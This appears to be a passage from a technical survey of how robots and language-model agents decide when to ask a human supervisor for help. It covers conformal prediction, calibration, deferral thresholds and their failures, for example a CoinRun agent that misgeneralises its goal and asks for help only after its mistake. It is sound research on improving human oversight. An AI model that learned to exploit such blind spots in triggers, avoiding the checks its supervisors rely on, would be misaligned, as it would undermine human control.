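The number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot can take 28 actions, two robots have 784 joint actions and fifteen have about 5 × 10²¹. A language model could write a short list of joint actions, as in KnowNo, but in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) found that such lists include a valid option less often as the team grows. A list of four included one at 95% of planning steps for one robot, 48% for three and 20% for ten.

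Their planner, S-ATLAS, lets the robots choose in turn. Each robot sees the choices already made and gets its own prediction set from its 28 actions, so the supervisor can see which robot is in doubt. Each calibration task's score uses the lowest confidence across all robots and steps, so the guarantee covers the team. In simulated household tasks with two robots and a 90% target, S-ATLAS asked for help 8% of the time with the language model Llama 3-8b. A planner that scored all 784 joint actions asked 30% of the time and took six times as long.

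Before asking the human, an unsure robot can also seek help from its teammates, in which case all the robots choose again in a different order. One reordering produced single-option sets in two of five scenarios where the first attempt had left several options. Wang and colleagues argue that this preserves the guarantee because the calibration tasks can use random orders too. But a guarantee for a random order doesn't obviously extend to an order that the system keeps because it produced small sets. They switched the feature off in their main tests.

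### No limit on requests

A conformal trigger can meet its target with a bad model by asking for help more often. With a 90% target, S-ATLAS asked about 4.4% of decisions with GPT-3.5, 8.9% with Llama 3-8b and 25% with the older Llama 2-7b. Ren and colleagues saw the same pattern with KnowNo in office-kitchen tasks with an 85% target. KnowNo asked in 67% of trials with Google's PaLM 2 and in 86% with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E over A and B. Both versions produced the right plan 87% of the time.

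*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reports an extreme case in which a small language model had to steer an agent around a grid using six actions and gave high confidence to wrong ones. At a 95% target, every prediction set contained all six actions, so the agent asked for help at every step, and the success guarantee held because the human was doing the whole task.

Training the model on 4,000 example missions cut requests to 12.7% of steps. The researchers then built the conformal cutoff into the training, penalising the model whenever the prediction set contained both the right action and the wrong action it rated most likely. This reduced requests to 9.7% of steps and raised the share of missions that needed no help from 41% to 50%. With an 85% target at test time, the same change cut requests from 3.7% to 1.0%.

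Better reasoning can have a similar effect without retraining. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) guide the language model to reason about the uncertainty in a task while it plans. Combining this with conformal prediction reduced unnecessary questions at the same guaranteed success rate.

Researchers can also design the sets to minimise something other than average size. KnowNo's sets have the smallest possible average size for their coverage if the model's confidences are accurate. But shrinking a set from five options to two helps a supervisor little, because the request still arrives, while shrinking it from two to one removes the request. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore designs the score to favour single-option sets. This often reduces the share of other sets by a large fraction, such as 20%, while increasing the average size only slightly.

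### An average over all cases

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes KnowNo's coverage guarantee as marginal, meaning that the 90% is an average over all cases and coverage can be lower for some kinds of case. If 5% of the items on the belt were e-cigarettes, the sorting robot could get every one of them wrong and still reach 90%, provided it did well on the rest. The model's confidence of 0.96 that the e-cigarette belongs in "recycle" produces a single-option set at any of the cutoffs above. Conformal prediction adjusts the threshold on the model's confidence, so it can't reveal uncertainty that the confidence doesn't reflect.

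The 90% guarantee covers all items, including those the robot asks about, so the robot can be less than 90% accurate when it acts alone. In a plant with two chutes, a set that holds both options always contains the right one. Suppose the robot asks about 40 items in 100, acts alone on the other 60, and the sets miss the right answer 10 times. All 10 misses fall among the 60, so about 17% of the robot's unsupervised decisions are wrong. The more a robot asks, the worse its remaining decisions can be without breaking the guarantee. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes KnowNo as limiting the risk of task failure without verifying individual actions.

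Ren and colleagues describe a case where a kitchen robot should have asked for help. A person told it to put the soda in the drawer, and there were two drawers. KnowNo's prediction set contained only the top one, so the robot didn't ask. The person did mean the top drawer, so the trial counted as a success, but the researchers attribute the choice to the language model's bias towards top drawers. If the person had meant the other drawer, the robot would have used the wrong one without asking.

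*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this by changing the score. It labels every reasonable reading of an ambiguous instruction as correct and bases the score on the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The guarantee is then that the set contains all the reasonable readings, so the robot would have to ask about the drawers in most such cases.

### The human and the arm

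KnowNo needs two further assumptions to turn its coverage guarantee into a guarantee of task success. The first is that the human picks the right option whenever the set contains it and stops the robot when it doesn't. Suppose a task has three steps, the robot asks for help at 58% of steps, and the supervisor answers one request in twenty wrongly (an illustrative rate). About 8% of tasks would then include at least one wrong answer, which the guarantee doesn't account for. If several options are acceptable, as when either a Coke or a Sprite will do, the proof for multi-step tasks also requires the human to pick the acceptable option that the model rates highest, so the system lists the options from highest to lowest rated. Ren and colleagues suggest that later work could build human error into the method.

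The guarantee also assumes that the robot can carry out its plans. In the kitchen, the robot's physical actions succeeded about 86% of the time. KnowNo's plans were right in 87% of trials, above the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

Yuan and colleagues drop this assumption. Their robot draws ten possible movements from its control model, predicts how each would turn out, and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then compares the descriptions with the instruction and can also answer "none of the above". The prediction set determines what kind of help the robot requests:

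- With one movement in the set, the robot carries it out.
- With several options, it asks a question in words, such as which bin the person meant.
- With only "none of the above", it asks a human to take the controls and correct its movement, and it later trains on the correction.

The researchers compared this with HG-DAgger, in which a human watches and takes over whenever they choose, and EnsembleDAgger, which triggers a request for human help when the models in an ensemble disagree. They measured the share of each run under human control, counting a spoken or written answer as one time step.

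| Task | Conformal method | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Inserting a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Fitting a nut on a peg (simulated) | 6% | 20% | 27% |

EnsembleDAgger did badly because a robot can have several good ways to grasp a cup. The models in the ensemble then propose different movements, and the trigger fires even though any of them would work. The comparison slightly favors the conformal method, since answering a question can take a person longer than one time step of the robot's movement. The conformal method's guarantee also assumes that the descriptions of the movements match what they would do.

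*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests candidate thresholds more directly, by counting how many tasks succeed in complete runs of the robot. A dropped cup therefore lowers the measured success rate just as a wrong plan does.

### When new cases differ from the old ones

The counting argument fails if the new items aren't like the calibration items. A plant that calibrated in July may receive very different rubbish after Christmas. Feliren and colleagues measured the effect with their navigation agents, which choose at each point whether to move to a neighbouring spot or stop. They calibrated in buildings the agents had trained in and tested in buildings the agents hadn't seen before.

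They first calibrated on individual steps, as if the steps were independent, using a score that is zero whenever the favourite option is right. The permitted error rate was 30%, and one agent's favourite was right at more than 70% of the calibration steps, so the cutoff was zero. Every prediction set therefore contained only the favourite, and the agent would never have asked for help. In the new buildings, its favourite was right at only about 62% of steps.

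Calibrating on whole routes worked much better. When the calibration and test routes came from the same pool of buildings, the share of routes with the right option in every set was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. In new buildings, that share fell below the target for five of the six combinations of agent and dataset. Average coverage per step stayed above the target throughout, but the sets were large. At a 10% error rate, that same agent's sets averaged 6.7 options, compared with about 2.7 under step-by-step calibration.

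Help can also create a mismatch, because it sends the agent to places it wouldn't have reached alone. Feliren and colleagues simulated a helper who knew the whole building and never made a mistake. The agent reached its goal on 71% of routes alone. When it asked about sets of more than eight options, it requested help 32% of the time and reached its goal on 91% of routes. When it asked about every set with more than one option, those figures rose to 69% and 99%. The researchers note, however, that the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to the assisted routes. KnowNo avoids this problem by calibrating on tasks in which every earlier step was correct. With a reliable supervisor, a robot stays on such a path until its prediction set first omits the correct option.

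A shift in the tasks doesn't always push coverage below the target. The agents in *CoFineLLM* were trained and calibrated in one kind of grid world, then tested in another with different objects. With a 95% target, coverage across 80 missions was 95.1% for the conventionally trained agent and 98.1% for the conformally trained one, though the theorem guaranteed neither result. Wang and colleagues point to robust versions of conformal prediction, which keep the guarantee for any new distribution of tasks within a chosen distance of the old one, but someone has to judge how far the distribution might shift.

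Exchangeability probably rarely holds for machines in continuous use. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses conformal thresholds to detect robot failures, lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operators' behaviour among the reasons its guarantees don't strictly hold after deployment.

### Recalibrating during use

An agent that keeps receiving answers can keep adjusting its cutoff. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, build on a rule that updates the cutoff q after every case:

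new q = q + γ(miss − α)

Here "miss" is 1 if the prediction set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α and γ both at 0.1, a miss raises the cutoff by 0.09, which makes later sets larger, and a hit lowers it by 0.01. One miss in ten cases leaves the cutoff where it started, so the long-run miss rate settles at 10%.

This guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, even if conditions change, so it doesn't need exchangeability. But it is weaker in another way, because it covers only the long-run miss rate. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the agent learns every right answer, the formula guarantees a miss rate between 9% and 11% after 1,000 cases, but only a rate of at most 21% after 100. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots usually work over limited periods. A week with a good average rate can also include many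 misses in a row after a sudden change.

In practice, a robot learns the right answer only when a human supplies it. Zhao and colleagues therefore divide each adjustment by the probability of getting an answer at that moment. If answers arrive for one case in ten, each counts ten times as much. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) had earlier noted a related gap: researchers had applied one leading online method only to forecasts, where past decisions don't affect later data.

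The resulting system, ConformalDAgger, works with movements instead of lists of options. Its prediction set is a range around the robot's intended movement, and the robot asks for help when that range becomes too wide. In a simulated test, a robot carried a cup to the place its expert preferred, and after several rounds the expert switched to a different place. In that round, the expert's share of control rose from about 20% to about 60% with ConformalDAgger but stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger. The switch didn't change the robot's surroundings, so it didn't make the ensemble's models disagree more. The robot also learned the new goal faster with ConformalDAgger. When the expert didn't change, the two methods performed about equally.

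The researchers still tuned by hand how wide the range must be before ConformalDAgger asks for help. The guarantee covers how often the range will contain the expert's movement, not how often the robot will ask or how many bad movements it will make alone. The method also depended on help the robot had not requested. In these tests, the expert stepped in at a random 20% of moments, which allowed the robot to detect that its confident movements were now wrong. If the expert had only answered requests, a robot with a narrow range would have received no answers, and its cutoff would not have changed.

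## How is the threshold chosen and checked?

An engineer can derive a trigger's threshold from the burden of requests and the harm from mistakes, from an acceptable error rate, or from the number of requests the supervisor has time to answer.

Costs lead to a threshold through Chow's rule, which needs no past cases but works only if the agent's probabilities are roughly right.

To set a threshold that meets a target error rate, the engineer needs past cases with known answers. Conformal prediction can use these cases, but its error rate is an average over all cases, including those the agent asks a human about. If only the unsupervised decisions matter, the engineer can try different thresholds on the past cases and choose the one that lets the agent act alone most often while at most, say, 5% of those actions are wrong.

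A threshold chosen this way has no margin for chance differences between samples. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, tested this method on models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity that sort users' messages into 59 types of request, such as setting an alarm. For each of 51 languages, they fitted a threshold to a 5% error rate on a random half of 1,000 messages and checked it on the other half. Over 200 random splits, the error rate on the second half averaged just over 5%, but it exceeded 5% in about half of the tests.

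A more cautious engineer accepts a threshold only if a statistical test gives 90% confidence that the true error rate is at most 5%. That takes at least 45 cases handled without a mistake, because an agent with a 5% error rate would still get 45 in a row right about one time in ten. With 300 labelled messages per language, a threshold passed the test in 63% of attempts for Microsoft's model, 55% for Perplexity's and 11% for OpenAI's. When none passed, every message would have gone to a person.

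A budget of requests needs past scores but no answers. Suppose the sorting plant's supervisor can deal with two items in ten, and a new model has just scored these ten. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Right chute? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

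The engineer sorts the scores and puts the threshold between the second and third lowest, for example at 0.87. The robot would then have asked about items I and J. ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds the same way, as percentiles of past values.

Ten scores are too few to set a threshold for real use. A threshold at the second lowest of ten could easily produce requests for between 3% and 45% of later items, while one at the 200th lowest of 1,000 would usually come within about 2.5 percentage points of 20%. Even with 1,000 scores, the number of requests will rise if more doubtful items come down the belt. A budget for requests also doesn't limit mistakes. If the model gets worse but its scores stay the same, the supervisor receives the same number of requests and the plant makes more errors.

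### Calibration and ranking

The new model is overconfident. Its scores for the ten items average 0.925, but it chose the right chute for only eight. The scores are badly calibrated, meaning they don't match how often the model is right. They still rank the answers perfectly, because both wrong answers have lower scores than all the right ones.

The cost method fails with these scores. Suppose a mistake costs 2.50 euros and a request for help costs 0.50 euros. The robot should then ask for help whenever its confidence is below 0.80. None of the ten scores is that low, so it never asks and makes two mistakes, which cost 5 euros. Asking about those two cases would have cost 1 euro. The budget method still works because it uses only the order of the scores. A target error rate also works if the engineer fits the threshold to labelled cases, because the true error rate can be measured from the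 labels.

Good calibration with poor ranking is a worse failure than the reverse. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence in every answer. Its calibration is almost perfect, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A common measure of ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. This chance is 50% for Grimbly's example, no better than guessing, and 100% for the sorting robot's new model.

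Engineers check calibration with a reliability diagram. They group cases by confidence and plot each group's average confidence against the share of its answers that were right. In a calibrated model, all the points lie on the diagonal. The sorting robot scored eight items at 0.90 or higher. Their average confidence was 0.95 and all eight answers were right, so their point lies slightly above the diagonal. The other two items averaged 0.825 and both answers were wrong, so their point lies far below it. The expected calibration error is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by group size. For the robot, it is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.825, or about 0.21. A real diagram needs hundreds of cases, and the result depends partly on how the engineer groups them.

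Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct the confidences. The engineer picks the softmax temperature, T, that best fits a set of labelled cases. With two chutes and T = 2, the ten confidences above would fall to between 0.67 and 0.91 and average 0.795, close to the true accuracy of 80%. Under the cost rule, the system would then ask a person about five items, including both mistakes. The order of the items by confidence would stay the same.

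With more than two options, temperature scaling can change how cases are ordered by confidence, though *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports that it rarely does. Suppose a model has eleven options. In one case, a single rival's logit is 1 point below the favourite's and the rest are far below. In another, all ten rivals are 4 points below. Before scaling, the favourite's confidence is 73% in the first case and 85% in the second. Scaling with T = 2 reverses the order by changing these to 62% and 42%.

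### The error curve

A plot of the error rate against the share of cases the agent handles alone shows the effect of every possible threshold. Researchers call this a risk-coverage curve. "Coverage" here means the share of cases the agent handles alone, which is unrelated to the coverage of prediction sets.

For the ten items, the error rate is zero as long as the robot handles no more than eight alone. It rises to one in nine, or 11%, when the robot handles nine, and to 20% when it handles all ten. No ranking could do better with a model that is right 80% of the time. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, the error rate would stay near 20% however often the robot asked for help.

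Grimbly used such curves to test seven open-weight language models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. Each model could decline its least confident answers until its error rate was no higher than in English. The models could then answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions, while a perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 51%. Recalibrating the scores for each language cut the average calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05, so an engineer who checked only calibration would have thought the problem was nearly solved. But the models could still answer only about 7.5% of the questions, because recalibration could not change how the answers were ranked.

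Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, break down the gap between a real curve and the ideal one. Some of the gap comes from poor ranking, and some from ambiguity, which no score can remove. Changes in conditions after training can widen it. Rabanser and Papernot find that rescaling the scores does little to improve the ranking. Methods that use more information do better, such as an ensemble or a second model that re-examines the features of each case.

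### One threshold for different groups

An overall curve can obscure large differences between types of cases. Yao and colleagues sent OpenAI's model the message "hey siri what's the time" in several languages. It identified the request correctly each time, with a confidence of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. At a threshold of 0.9, only the English speaker would have received an automatic answer.

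Across all languages' versions of the messages, that threshold let the model handle 59% of messages alone in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Part of the difference is justified, because the model made more mistakes in most languages other than English. But even among messages that a model understood in both English and another language, all three models handled the English version alone more often, by 9 to 12 percentage points on average. The calibration error of OpenAI's model was about the same in every language, so a calibration check would not have revealed this gap.

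Even when each language had its own threshold, fitted to the same 5% error rate, the share of messages the models handled without human help was 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than in the average other language. Some gap is expected because a model that makes more mistakes in a language usually has to pass on more messages to stay within 5%. Translating every message into English first reduced the gap to about 1 point at the 0.9 threshold, but a gap of 7 to 14 points remained with separate thresholds at a 5% error rate.

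Those speakers lose time, but other groups can face more errors. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) tested models that had learned misleading shortcuts. For example, a model meant to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays may learn to look for the chest tubes that doctors use to treat it. The model then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

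Jones and colleagues found that declining more cases raised average accuracy on all five of their datasets, but helped the least accurate group less than the others. In a test of sentence comparison, answering half the cases instead of all of them raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. In a test of recognising hair colour in photographs, declining more cases lowered the worst group's accuracy. The model was more likely to be wrong in that group when it was more confident, so a higher threshold removed a larger share of its right answers than of its mistakes. They largely solved this by training models to be about equally accurate for every group before setting a threshold, which requires knowing the groups during training.

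Some differences in deferral rates between groups don't need correcting. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) describes models that predict how pupils will answer mathematics questions and decline to make about a fifth of the predictions. The rates were almost equal for boys and girls, but rose from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones, most likely because older pupils get harder questions. Equal rates across school years would require a separate threshold for each year, which would probably send humans more easy cases and fewer hard ones.

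### The threshold is a boundary too

The sorting robot's original trigger stops the belt for a box with a margin of 0.199 but not for one with a margin of 0.201. The trigger replaces the single decision boundary, at 0.50 confidence in "recycle", with two, at 0.40 and 0.60, where the robot switches between asking and acting. A speck of grease can still change what happens to a box near either boundary.

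Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no device can guarantee an either-or decision about a continuously varying input within a fixed time. His example is the old puzzle of an ass that stands between two bales of hay and starves because it can't choose. Suppose the ass's position after an hour depends continuously on where it starts, and that if it starts at either bale, it stays there. Some starting points in between must then leave it between the bales after an hour, and the same argument applies to any length of time.

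Lamport gives the example of a driver who has stopped at a railway crossing and must decide whether to cross before a train arrives. Some arrival times would leave the car on the track. Lamport writes that having the driver wait whenever he is unsure "merely pushes the decision back one level", because he must then decide whether he is unsure. Asking a human adds a third option but leaves the same problem. Random noise doesn't help either, because it is as likely to cause indecision as to end it.

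The principle is less alarming in practice because, as Lamport explains, the chance that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time, so a short delay makes failure extremely unlikely. Making it safe to wait also helps. For example, a driver approaching a tree who can always stop in time will never hit it, even if he takes a while to choose a side.

A single flip between asking and acting also does little harm if the threshold is based on accurate estimates of loss, because the two options have the same expected loss there. Flips are a bigger problem when an agent decides many times a second and keeps switching. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, describes a simulated robot with two equally long routes around an obstacle. If it replans at every step, rounding errors can make it choose first one route and then the other, so it moves back and forth at the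 fork. Howard suggests making the robot commit to a choice for a short time, or switch only if the new route is better by a set margin. The examples are simple grid worlds, so they show how the problem arises but not how common it is.

### Separate thresholds for asking and resuming

Thermostats use two thresholds to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds, a technique called hysteresis. The same technique works for handovers. The agent asks a human when its margin falls below the lower threshold and resumes only when the margin rises above the higher one.

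Suppose a robot's margins at six successive moments are 0.21, 0.19, 0.22, 0.18, 0.23 and 0.45 (illustrative numbers). With a single threshold of 0.20, control changes hands four times. If the robot hands over control below 0.20 and takes it back only above 0.40, control changes hands twice. But the human keeps control for longer, including at moments when the robot might have managed alone.

LazyDAgger, one of the methods in the peg-insertion comparison, builds on this idea. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, started from SafeDAgger, which predicts whether the robot's action would differ too much from the human's. SafeDAgger uses one prediction both to call the human and to take control back, so it often takes control back too early. LazyDAgger made two changes to the handback:

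- While the human is in control, it compares the human's actual action with the one the robot would have taken, so it no longer relies on a prediction.
- The difference must fall below a stricter threshold than the one for asking. In tests on three simulated walking and running robots, it was a tenth of the asking threshold for two robots and half of it for the third.

During training, LazyDAgger also adds small random errors to the human's actions, so that the training data includes recoveries from more situations. It made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer context switches than SafeDAgger on the three robots and trained them at least as well. The supervisor in these tests was another program.

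Hoque and colleagues then tested both triggers on a real robot arm that had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth under a person's supervision. Over ten trials each, LazyDAgger needed 21 context switches and succeeded eight times, while SafeDAgger needed 53 and succeeded twice. The person made 43 movements with LazyDAgger and 34 with SafeDAgger, so the help came in fewer but longer turns. Because the thresholds for asking for help and resuming control were equal in this test, the improvement came from checking the human's actual actions. Only the simulations tested the gap between thresholds.

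Choosing two thresholds takes more work than choosing one. Hoque and colleagues began with SafeDAgger's budget method, which marks about 20% of the initial data as unsafe, and then adjusted both thresholds by hand. They had to rerun the experiment after each change, which would take more of a human supervisor's time.

### Random questions

Both of LazyDAgger's failures with the cloth happened because the robot never handed control to the human, even though its action was far from what the human would have done. Better rules for handing control back to the robot can't prevent such failures, and when the trigger doesn't fire, there is no evidence that it should have.

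One solution is to make asking partly random. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni (2006), in *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification*, studied programs that learn to classify items one at a time and can pay for the right answer. Their programs ask with probability

b / (b + margin)

where b is a positive number that sets how often they ask. With b = 0.1, the chance of asking is 50% at a margin of 0.1 and 10% at a margin of 0.9. The chance changes smoothly, from 34% at a margin of 0.19 to 32% at 0.21, so two nearly identical cases have nearly the same chance of reaching a human. The outcome for each one still depends on a random draw.

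Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that, with a suitable b, the upper limit on the expected number of mistakes is the same as for a program that is given every answer. The best b depends on data the engineer doesn't have beforehand. When the researchers tested the rule on 40,000 news stories, it classified them clearly better than a program that requested just as many answers but at random. The advantage shrank as the share of stories for which answers were requested rose from 29% to 72%.

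This rule was designed for learning, and it has a drawback as a safety trigger. With b = 0.1, the robot would send the greasy pizza box, whose margin is 0.10, to a human only half the time. A plant could instead have the robot ask a human about every item whose margin is below a fixed threshold and a random few above it.

Those few questions are the only check on cases the trigger would otherwise let through. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) describes a learner that gets no feedback on the cases it doesn't ask about. The e-cigarette had a margin of 0.92, so a fixed threshold of 0.20 would let through every e-cigarette that looked the same. With the random rule and b = 0.1, each has a 9.8% chance of reaching the supervisor. The chance that at least one does is 64% after ten e-cigarettes and 95% after thirty.

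Random checks can also measure the error rate among confident decisions. If 1% of them were wrong, 300 checks would find at least one mistake 95% of the time. If some decisions are more likely to be checked than others, the engineer has to weight the answers to correct for it, as Zhao and colleagues did when they recalibrated their robot. Suppose the supervisor checks 50 items that each had a 50% chance of being checked and finds 20 errors, then checks 10 that each had a 10% chance and finds 1. The raw error rate is 21 in 60, or 35%. But the first group represents about 100 items with 40 errors, and the second about 100 items with 10 errors, so the best estimate of the error rate across all the items is 25%.

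## Do the triggers fire before the mistake?

A request for help can prevent a mistake only if it comes beforehand. An error curve doesn't measure this timing, because it treats every decision as a separate case, while a robot's failure often builds up over many steps. A trigger can do well on such a curve and still stop the robot just after it has dropped a cup. Researchers have therefore run agents through whole tasks and checked when their triggers fired.

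### The coin and the wall

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran one of the most direct tests in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned simply to run right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent ignored it and ran on to the right-hand wall. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent learns a goal that coincides with the intended one during training but not afterwards.

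A second agent, trained on the test levels, stood in for the supervisor. Whenever a trigger fired, this expert chose the action for one time step. The researchers tried five triggers on 1,000 levels each:

- a low probability for the agent's most likely action
- a low raw score for that action
- a low probability for the action the agent actually took, which it draws at random according to its probabilities
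- a low raw score for the action taken
- high entropy across all the actions

All five did better than the agent acting alone, even when requests were rare, and none did significantly better than the others. But most of the requests came at the right-hand wall, where the coin had been during training. The agent rarely asked for help when it met the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was what had changed. Its uncertainty rose only after the mistake, when it had reached the wall and the level hadn't ended.

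Counting the requests would not have revealed the problem either. The researchers set each threshold at a percentile of the values from the training levels, so that a trigger would fire at, for example, 20% of time steps there. It also fired at very nearly 20% of steps in the test levels, where the coin had been moved. On the whole, the agent was about as confident in the test levels as in training.

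An agent that asked for help at random, as often as the triggers did, did significantly better than all five of them. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because many of its requests came early. Suppose the coin is 30 steps from the start (an illustrative number). An agent that asks at a random 10% of steps has a 96% chance of asking at least once before it passes the coin, while an agent that asks only at the wall has already passed it.

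The researchers also tried an anomaly detector, which learns what the training levels look like and measures how far a new situation is from them. When applied to the raw screen, it did only slightly better than the five triggers, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels. When applied to the agent's internal state (the numbers inside the network just before it scores the actions), it did about as well as asking for help at random. Even then, the researchers found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of a misplaced coin.

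To find out how much better a trigger could be, they trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Both far outperformed everything else, though a real designer usually couldn't train on the test levels. The program given the screen asked at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal state asked at 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

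Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin. Running right had earned the reward in every training level, so the network did not need to recognize the coin. If two screens that differ only in the coin produce the same internal state, they also produce the same action scores. No threshold on entropy or any other measure computed from those scores can then separate the two screens. This also applies to the margin between the top two actions, although none of the five triggers used it. The evidence for this conclusion is indirect because it comes from where the second program asked for help, not from a direct search for the coin in the internal state.

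### Nineteen environments

CoinRun could be an unusual case, so Danesh, Trinh and colleagues built YRC-Bench (YRC stands for "yield and request control") in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025). The benchmark has 3 grid mazes, 11 video games (including CoinRun) and 5 simulated robot-arm tasks. In each environment, a novice agent mastered one set of tasks, then faced a different set with help from an expert program that could already do them.

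For each step under the expert's control, the benchmark subtracts a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. Suppose, for illustration, that the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps and α is 0.5. The deduction is then 0.05 points per step, so an agent that earns the full 10 points with 40 steps of help scores 8. The final score combines results for several values of α up to 1. When α is 1, an agent that leaves the whole task to the expert scores about zero.

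The designers also had to choose thresholds without seeing the test tasks. They tested candidate thresholds on the training tasks, using the novice in place of the expert and an undertrained copy of the novice in place of the novice, and kept the threshold that worked best.

They compared 23 methods. Sixteen needed no training on the test tasks:

- always asking, never asking, and tossing a coin at every step
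- asking at random at a rate chosen in the rehearsal
- five triggers based on the novice's scores, one of which was the margin
- seven versions of an anomaly detector, each with different inputs

The other seven were programs that learned when to ask by practising on the test tasks and served as a measure of what was possible.

No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. If the winners had been picked at random from the 16 practical methods, the luckiest would typically have won about three too, so the results give little reason to prefer any one of them. Random asking beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. The score triggers, taken together, significantly outperformed the anomaly detector in 10 environments, a worse result for anomaly detection than the CoinRun study found. But Danesh and colleagues ran the detector with a software library's default settings,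 so a tuned version might have done better.

Choosing each threshold with full knowledge of the test tasks barely helped in most environments, though CoinRun was one of two clear exceptions. Replacing the trigger with a program that had practised on the test tasks helped substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. So the main problem with the triggers was usually that comparing one number with a threshold was too simple a way to tell when help was worth having, not that the threshold was badly placed.

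The practised programs also did better in 15 of the 19 environments when they could see the raw situation in addition to the novice's internal state or scores. Danesh and colleagues think this suggests that an agent trained only to do its task does not acquire uncertainty information that a trigger can easily use. This agrees with the CoinRun diagnosis and covers a much wider range of tasks.

### Learning when a supervisor would step in

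Another approach trains the trigger on a supervisor's behaviour. Cai and colleagues did this because ensemble disagreement can miss the moments when a human would step in, as their driving examples showed. In their method, AIM (adaptive intervention mechanism), an expert first watches two practice runs and steps in at will. A network then learns to assign −1 to the expert's actions and +1 to any agent action that differs too much from the expert's in the same situation.

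A second part of the training passes these values backwards in time, so a situation that usually leads to a disagreement gets a higher value before the disagreement happens. The agent asks for help when the value is among the highest 5% it has seen. As the agent acts more like the expert, the values fall and it asks for help less often.

Several agents, each trained with a different trigger, received the same 2,000 steps of expert control and then drove alone on new roads. The agent trained with AIM completed 82% of its drives, compared with 60% for EnsembleDAgger, 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. Without the part that passes values backwards, AIM's completion rate fell to 57%, so anticipation seems to account for much of its advantage. On a simple road with traffic cones and a roadblock, AIM triggered requests for help only near the obstacles, while ThriftyDAgger also triggered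 them on straight stretches that the agent had already driven many times.

The expert in these experiments was a trained network, and Cai and colleagues did no experiments with real people, so the "human" whose judgement the uncertainty estimate failed to match was probably also a program. The tests also slightly favour AIM, because the researchers judged the timing of requests partly by how far the agent's actions differed from the expert's, and AIM learns to predict that difference.

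### Token uncertainty on a robot arm

The timing is harder to judge with robot arms. KnowNo could compare five written options, but many newer arms run on vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Such a model may never make a single clear choice. An arm can drift a few millimetres off target at each step until its gripper closes and misses the object.

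*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) studied π₀-FAST, a model that outputs each short burst of robot movement as a string of tokens, much as a language model outputs text. For every token, the researchers recorded the entropy, the probability of the chosen token, and separate estimates of ambiguity and unfamiliarity. A small network then used the whole sequence of measurements to predict whether the robot needed help at that step.

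They trained one version of this network on an expert's labels, which marked every step where the planned movement would not advance the task. They trained a second version only on whether each run succeeded or failed. For comparison, they set conformal thresholds on a single uncertainty score per step, aiming to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help.

The tests used a physical robot arm in a toy kitchen, with tasks such as lifting a carrot or putting a pot in the sink. The arm did 160 runs in familiar arrangements and 469 with moved or unfamiliar objects. For each trigger, the table shows the share of steps needing help that it caught and the share of its requests that fell on such steps.

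| Trigger | Familiar: caught | Familiar: requests needed | Changed: caught | Changed: requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on step labels | 78% | 80% | 43% | 73% |
| Network trained on run outcomes | 19% | 85% | 10% | 71% |
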